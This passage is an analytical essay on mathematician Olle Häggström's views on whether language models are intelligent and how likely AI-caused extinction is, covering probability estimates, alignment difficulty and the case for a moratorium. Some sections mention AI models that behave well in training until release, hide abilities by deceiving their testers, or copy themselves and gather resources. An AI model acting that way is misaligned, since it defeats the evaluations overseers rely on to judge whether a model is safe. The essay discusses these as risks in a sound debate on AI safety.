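Another argument is that language models only predict the next word. Häggström thinks this confuses what a model is trained to do with what it does afterwards. Evolution "trained" humans to have as many surviving descendants as possible, but that poorly describes what people want and doesn't explain why they use contraception. He thinks that dismissing GPT-4's explanation of why we should wear seat belts as mere word prediction is as odd as dismissing the same advice from a driving instructor as a mere attempt to reproduce.

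He admits that he might have made this mistake himself a couple of years earlier. He adds that the description isn't quite true even of the training, because after the word-prediction stage developers also adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly. Johansson used this preference training to explain why ChatGPT seems so perceptive.

The comparison with evolution shows that a simple training goal can produce something much richer, but not that this has happened in a language model. Häggström writes that we know very little about what drives, if any, emerge during training, so he has no more right than his critics to assume what goes on inside the models. We therefore have to judge them by their behaviour. The PaLM riddle supports his view, while Arkoudas's logic problem counts against it.

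### No contact with the world

Critics also argue that a language model cannot know what "chair" means because it has never seen or touched a chair. Häggström replies that humans have no direct contact with chairs either. Light and sound carry information to our sense organs, which send signals to the brain, much as text carries information to a language model. He adds that he can think about the Big Bang, quarks and the number 42 without having encountered any of them.

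This is the least convincing of the three replies. When we look at a chair, the light comes from the chair, and we can walk around it or sit on it to check what we saw. A model trained only on text depends on descriptions by people who have done those things. Häggström grants that there are differences but cannot see why any of them should be fundamental. A critic could reasonably say that the ability to act on an object and observe the result is fundamental, and that because humans have this ability, the revised argument does not also rule out human intelligence.

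The argument may still fail for other reasons. People learn a great deal from books about places they will never visit, and their thoughts about those places have meaning. A model's lack of contact with the world seems more likely to limit its understanding than to rule it out.

### What his answer leaves open

Häggström's test can show that an argument is bad, but a bad argument may still have a true conclusion, so he also needs the evidence from PaLM and GPT-4. Together, the test and this evidence make a strong case against Sundin's "not even a little". The test also covers only the arguments he lists. When a reader of the April post brought up the linguist Noam Chomsky's criticism of ChatGPT, Häggström answered that Chomsky was confused in the same ways. The reader objected, with some justification, that Häggström had not discussed what Chomsky said.

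His answer is even weaker as a reply to Johansson. A system can have some intelligence and still stop improving well before it transforms the economy, and Häggström conceded in 2023 that language models might lack something crucial and be about to hit a ceiling. He and Johansson disagreed over how likely progress was to continue and how much to do about it in advance. On those questions, Häggström needed his separate reasons for trusting scaling. Those reasons are evidence about a trend, and comparing language models with humans cannot strengthen them.

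### The dispute in 2026

The critics' case has since become much harder to make, above all in mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He used Claude, the company's AI, to find the proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

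Claude's proof counts as reasoning by Arkoudas's own standards. He defined reasoning as making and justifying arguments, regarded all mathematical proofs as deductive, and wanted a system to reach the right answer for the right reasons. A proof that passes a step-by-step check does that, and Claude could not have memorised a proof that nobody had found before. The result doesn't refute his verdict on GPT-4, since Claude is a different and much later system. But anyone who took his 21 problems as a sign that language models would stay bad at logic was wrong within about three years.

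In May 2026, Häggström published a post about his own subject, *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, in *Crunch Time for Humanity*. Its subtitle described AI as "poised to reshape the discipline beyond recognition". The proof six months later supports that forecast, though it is weaker evidence about transformative AI. Alpöge guided the approach until, in words Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Lean also catches errors, so a system can make many wrong attempts and still produce a correct proof. There is no such check when running a company or trying to win a political struggle. The proof also doesn't show how much of the improvement since GPT-4 came from scale and how much from new methods.

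Some sceptics still make the older arguments. In May 2026 the legal researcher Michael Davis (2026) asked whether AI that gives "statistically probable answers" and is not really conscious is intelligent. On consciousness, Häggström argues that intelligence is about what someone can do, while consciousness is about what it feels like to be them. Others have gone further than he did in 2023. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that, by reasonable standards, some AI systems are already generally intelligent.

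Sceptics now have a stronger case against the forecasts than against the claim that today's models are intelligent. Häggström has used METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete to argue for short timelines. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* describes an analysis of this graph by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who call it "misguided" to predict the abilities of future AI from it. One can accept that criticism and still think that today's models are intelligent. Häggström has also come to see the debate differently, and in July 2026 he suggested in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* that the deepest disagreement may be between two views of what makes AI dangerous, rather than between optimists and critics.

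## How likely does he think catastrophe is, and how did that change?

In August 2025, Häggström wrote that the risk of AI wiping out humanity was "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". His earlier statements mostly give no numbers, and they are easy to misread because they concern different probabilities.

Some estimates give the chance of disaster if a superintelligence arrives with goals that conflict with ours. The overall chance of extinction is lower, because superintelligence might never arrive, or might arrive with acceptable goals. The risk from releasing one particular model is usually lower still, because it is only one release among many.

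Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives, a 50% chance that it is misaligned if it does, and a 70% chance that it then kills everyone. The overall risk is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%, although this person thinks a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

People also disagree about whether "doom" means only human extinction or includes lesser disasters, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Häggström's 2025 figure is for extinction.

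### What he said before he gave a figure

Two weeks after GPT-4's release, Häggström (2023), in *OpenAI and the Manhattan project*, defended comparing the AI race to the building of the first atomic bomb. Four days earlier, in *Ny Teknik*, he had written that if we solve alignment, AGI's arrival will be the best thing that has ever happened to us, but that if we don't, it will probably be our demise. He did not estimate how likely we are to fail at alignment in the opening of the *Ny Teknik* article.

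That same week, the journalist Joachim Kerpner (2023) quoted him in *The expert's alarm* as saying that the biggest risk was "that we create an AI that destroys us". He could consider this the biggest risk without thinking it likely. In the same interview, he said that AI might be the key to solving all our major social, climate and resource problems.

In the Fri Tanke afterword that September, he argued that the overall risk had risen since 2021, because transformative AI might come sooner than he had thought and alignment research had not sped up to match. In 2021 he had placed most hope in a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences and learns what they are by watching how people behave. By 2023 he suspected that this was still a version of the older approach, in which an AI maximises a fixed function. The function would now refer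 to preferences stored in human brains and include a penalty for getting at them by forbidden means such as surgery.

Most companies relied instead on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Häggström admitted that he had been wrong to leave this method out of the first edition, but he did not expect it to work on a superintelligence. It might make a model behave well 99 times out of 100, which is tolerable in a chatbot but not in an AI that could take over the world. Human raters also cannot reliably judge work that is too complex for them to follow, such as whether a 100,000-line program written by an AI hides malicious code.

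He said his mood had changed from cautious optimism to something more like a worried frown. His argument is a good reason to think the risk had gone up, provided alignment takes time to solve. It does not show how high the risk was initially or how much it rose.

Häggström appears not to have published a numerical estimate of the risk between 2022 and 2024. The afterword, Kerpner's interview and two 2024 blog posts that discuss the risk at length do not include one. The first post, *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk* (Häggström, 2024), defends the physicist Max Tegmark, who had said on Swedish radio that AI would "probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Mathias Sundin had called this a promise of "certain doom" in Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024). Häggström replied that "probably" expresses uncertainty, and that Tegmark had gone on to describe a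 much better future if we change course.

He added that he shared Tegmark's position that a bright future is possible if we proceed with enough caution. He did not say that he agreed with "probably", so this endorsement does not show that he put the risk above 50%.

### How hard is alignment?

The chance that alignment fails depends on how difficult it is, which Häggström thinks nobody knows. He expresses this uncertainty with a scale of difficulty that Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, published in June 2023. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo project and P vs NP, to impossible. P vs NP is, roughly, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and by 2023 computer scientists had failed to answer it for half a century. Olah recommends spreading our probability for alignment's difficulty over the scale and doing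 research to narrow it down.

Häggström put alignment at least around the middle of the difficulty scale, and definitely not far toward the easy end. He conceded that he could not be sure, because some unknown feature of all sufficiently capable AI might make the problem solve itself.

Häggström reads Eliezer Yudkowsky as putting nearly all his probability on alignment being somewhere between as hard as P vs NP and impossible. Yudkowsky thinks humanity could probably solve alignment if it had a century and could learn from its mistakes. But if the first attempt with a superintelligence fails, we may lose control and get no second try. Laboratory practice might not help enough, because an AI that recognises it is in training can behave well until its release.

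Häggström takes these arguments very seriously, but in his June 2024 essay on optimism and pessimism he wrote that Yudkowsky's view "does look overconfident to me". In May 2026 he said he gave somewhat more credence to alignment turning out to be easy than Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His main reason was that we might all be confused about such a difficult question. He had also studied one way alignment could turn out to be easy, which he had called unlikely in 2023. In that scenario, an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent being discovers it and feels compelled to follow it, and it favours keeping humans around.

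Häggström and Yudkowsky both expect alignment to be hard, but Häggström is less certain of it, so other things being equal, his estimate of the overall risk should be lower. We can't tell from the scale how much lower, because the risk also depends on how much time we have. For example, a problem as hard as the Apollo project is manageable in ten years but probably hopeless in one.

Olah's scale also changed Häggström's mind about whether Yudkowsky should be so gloomy in public. Through 2022 and early 2023, he agreed with critics who thought Yudkowsky's pessimism would demoralise researchers. He now thinks that if Yudkowsky has good reasons to consider the problem extremely hard, others need to hear them, since false confidence could lead a developer to release an AI that only looked safe in the laboratory. Häggström worries more about excessive pessimism over whether humanity can agree not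 to build dangerous AI. That pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a company or country that expects its rivals to race has less reason to hold back.

### The risk from a single release

When he discusses individual models, Häggström often returns to an episode from the Manhattan project. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but they wrote at the end of their report that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental support "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". When the project carried out the first nuclear test in July 1945, those in charge did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not ignite.

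Häggström saw a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released with the model in March 2023 (his 2025 paper mistakenly gives the date as April). After preliminary tests by an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. OpenAI also wrote that further research was needed to characterise the risks fully, but it released the model anyway. In the afterword, Häggström wondered whether an OpenAI employee had planted the sentence about further research as a discreet warning, though he offered no evidence.

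The comparison shows that a small group can accept a risk to everyone before ruling it out. But the physicists' report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so it is only indirect evidence of what they believed beforehand. Calls for further research are also routine in scientific writing. The comparison gives no probability of disaster for GPT-4, and neither does the model's harmless release, because a gamble with a 1% risk turns out well 99 times out of 100.

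In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (August 2025), Häggström wrote that there are no reliable estimates of the risk from releasing a new model. Companies test their models first, but no finite set of tests can cover everything users will try, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. The tests are also partly circular, because a model that can deceive its testers can hide its abilities, so the results are trustworthy only if we already know that the model isn't deceiving us. Häggström concluded that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model, and that they had failed to do so.

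### Double digits and the Faust parameter

In the same paper, he put the probability of extinction "well into" double digits, which suggests more than 10 or 11% but could mean 20% or 80%. He called this a judgement that others could contest, and gave neither a range nor a deadline.

Such figures are not unusual among people who work on AI. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk of things going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25% in 2023. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

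Häggström gave his figure while discussing how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of AI-caused extinction that a person would accept in return for AI's benefits, and had put his own at 2%. Aaronson reasoned that AI might save humanity from some of the many other things that threaten it. Häggström did not give a number for his own parameter, writing only that it was far above 10<sup>−30</sup>, a risk too small to bother with, and far below the current risk.

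He considered setting the limit by a simple calculation of expected deaths. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which seems far too many for a single product. But philosophers and decision theorists disagree about how far to trust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He took the result seriously but did not treat it as decisive.

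He warned against applying a limit like 2% to each new model separately. If every release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 78% after 12 releases and about 49% after 35, when extinction is more likely than survival. With several companies releasing new models, 35 releases might not take long.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. If there is instead a 2% chance that alignment is too hard for us, in which case some model eventually kills everyone, and every model is safe otherwise, then the total risk stays at 2% however many models companies release. But later models will be more capable, so the risk per release could rise. Aaronson's limit applied to AI development as a whole, so the calculation is an objection to applying it to each release, not to the limit itself.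 To keep the total at 2% over 35 equally risky and independent releases, the risk from each would have to be less than about 0.06%.

### Why he came to favour stopping

Well before he published a figure, Häggström gave up his 2021 objection that the incentives to continue developing AI were too strong for it to be halted. During 2022 he began to compare slowing AI down with solving alignment in time. Both looked enormously hard, but humanity had to manage at least one, so it made less and less sense to him to dismiss a slowdown merely because it was hard.

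When Häggström raised the idea of slowing AI down in his December 2022 lecture, he was nervous about coming across as a Luddite. A week later the researcher Katja Grace published a long essay in favour of thinking about a slowdown, and his nervousness eased. In his post of 1 March 2023, where he withdrew his old advice, he still considered slowing AI by law precarious, but he thought technical solutions had become just as precarious.

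Three weeks later he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He later wrote that most of the signatories knew the proposal was neither realistic nor sufficient, and that its real purpose was to draw attention to the risks. The letter did draw attention to them, though a critic might reasonably object that people should sign only proposals they believe in.

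On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Häggström signed this too, and thought it could summarize the main message of his book. The statement did not commit signatories to a pause, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

He soon went further. That November, in *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, Häggström (2023) proposed an ethical principle for those three executives, that anyone who worries that what they are about to build might kill everyone should not build it, even if a neighbour might be building the same thing. In his May 2025 talk in Lund, he said he wanted to pull the emergency brake on the most powerful systems so that alignment research could catch up, and that he still believed a catastrophe could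 be prevented.

### Is he a doomsday prophet?

In his May 2026 post on how humanity could survive, Häggström wrote that there was "a real risk" that humanity would be gone by the early 2030s or even sooner, but that he was not claiming this would happen. Critics have accused him of shouting from the rooftops that we are all going to die. He answered that saying there is a risk of something is very different from saying it will happen. He wrote that people who buy fire insurance understand this difference, but that more than one science professor had struggled with it.

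This answers the charge as far as it concerns the overall risk. His critics' confusion is easier to understand when he discusses what would happen if alignment fails, because there he does make a conditional prediction.

The post also describes three ways humanity might survive. A technical obstacle might stop AI from improving before it can overpower us. Alignment might turn out to be much easier than expected, or even happen by default. Or humanity might halt the race to superintelligence and maintain the moratorium at least until there are guarantees that continuing is safe. Häggström thought all three plausible enough to take seriously, and noted that they can combine, as when an obstacle delays superintelligence long enough for us to solve alignment.

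He used this to explain where he disagreed with people who oppose a moratorium. He reasoned that most of them must be confident that AI will stall or that alignment will be easy, and he asked them to say how confident they are and why. The request is fair, but some opponents may accept a considerable risk because they expect enormous benefits from AI or fear what a government would need to do to enforce a moratorium.

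### Do his reasons support a double-digit figure?

In a 2026 comment thread on his blog, a reader similarly asked Häggström where his double-digit estimates came from and whether he could show a calculation. He replied that the problem was too complicated for one, but that he thought the situation as a whole pointed strongly to extinction as the default outcome if we build superintelligence in the near future. His reasons included the arguments about AI goals from the older literature and the lack of any remotely convincing plan for alignment. He added that it would take a lot of wishful thinking to put the risk as low as 20% if we built superintelligence in anything like present circumstances.

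When the reader pressed him, he wrote that a calculation can either provide insight or serve as decoration that makes an argument look more precise than it is. He said he could easily improvise one, but it would only be decoration, which his professional ethics forbade. The reader answered that others could check a calculation and update it as new evidence came in.

Both have a point. A made-up model can make a guess look more authoritative than it is. But "well into" double digits is already a quantitative claim, and without stated assumptions, nobody can tell which new facts should raise or lower it. His reasons also mainly concern what happens if we build superintelligence soon. The overall risk also depends on whether we build it, and he considers both an obstacle and a moratorium real possibilities.

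In his framework, a double-digit estimate does not require great pessimism about any one of the three ways we might survive. Suppose that these are the only ways, that they are independent, and that each has a 40% chance of happening. The chance that all three fail is then 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 22%. To get below 10%, each would need a chance of about 54% or more. This calculation doesn't establish his figure, since the inputs are invented and a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive.

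Dividing up the problem differently can give a much lower answer. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why*, Robins (2025) assigns probabilities to eleven claims that would each undercut the case for doom, such as that AI won't be a physical threat or that intelligence brings moral goodness. If three independent ways to survive each have a 25% chance, the risk is about 42%. With eleven, it is about 4%. A longer list may include possibilities that Häggström overlooks, but it may also count overlapping ones more than once. A follow-up, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, gives a figure six times as high, mostly because the model changed rather than because of new evidence. That lends some support to Häggström's distrust of such calculations.

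There is also a statistical case for a lower number. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates applied standard methods of uncertainty analysis and arrived at about 1.6%, arguing that we are more likely to live in a low-risk world than people had believed. But the average risk can be higher than the typical one. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the most likely risk is 1% but the average is 5.9%. Someone deciding whether to build superintelligence doesn't know which case is true, so the average is what matters. AI researchers' estimates are spread out in a similar way. In a 2023 survey, their median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years was 5%, while the mean was 14.4%.

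On this evidence, a double-digit estimate and one of around 5% are both reasonable. Häggström's arguments are strongest against people who are sure that the risk is negligible, since they must be confident that something will prevent a catastrophe. His arguments give less support to the claim that the risk is well above 10%, which rests largely on his judgement.

The difference may not matter for some purposes. Chappell (2026) argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that uncertainty is enough to justify caution and research when the stakes are this high. The difference matters more to someone weighing a halt against what AI might offer. The reader who asked for the calculation would accept a 1% risk of extinction for a 99% chance of good lives lasting a thousand years, and would seriously consider a 20% risk.
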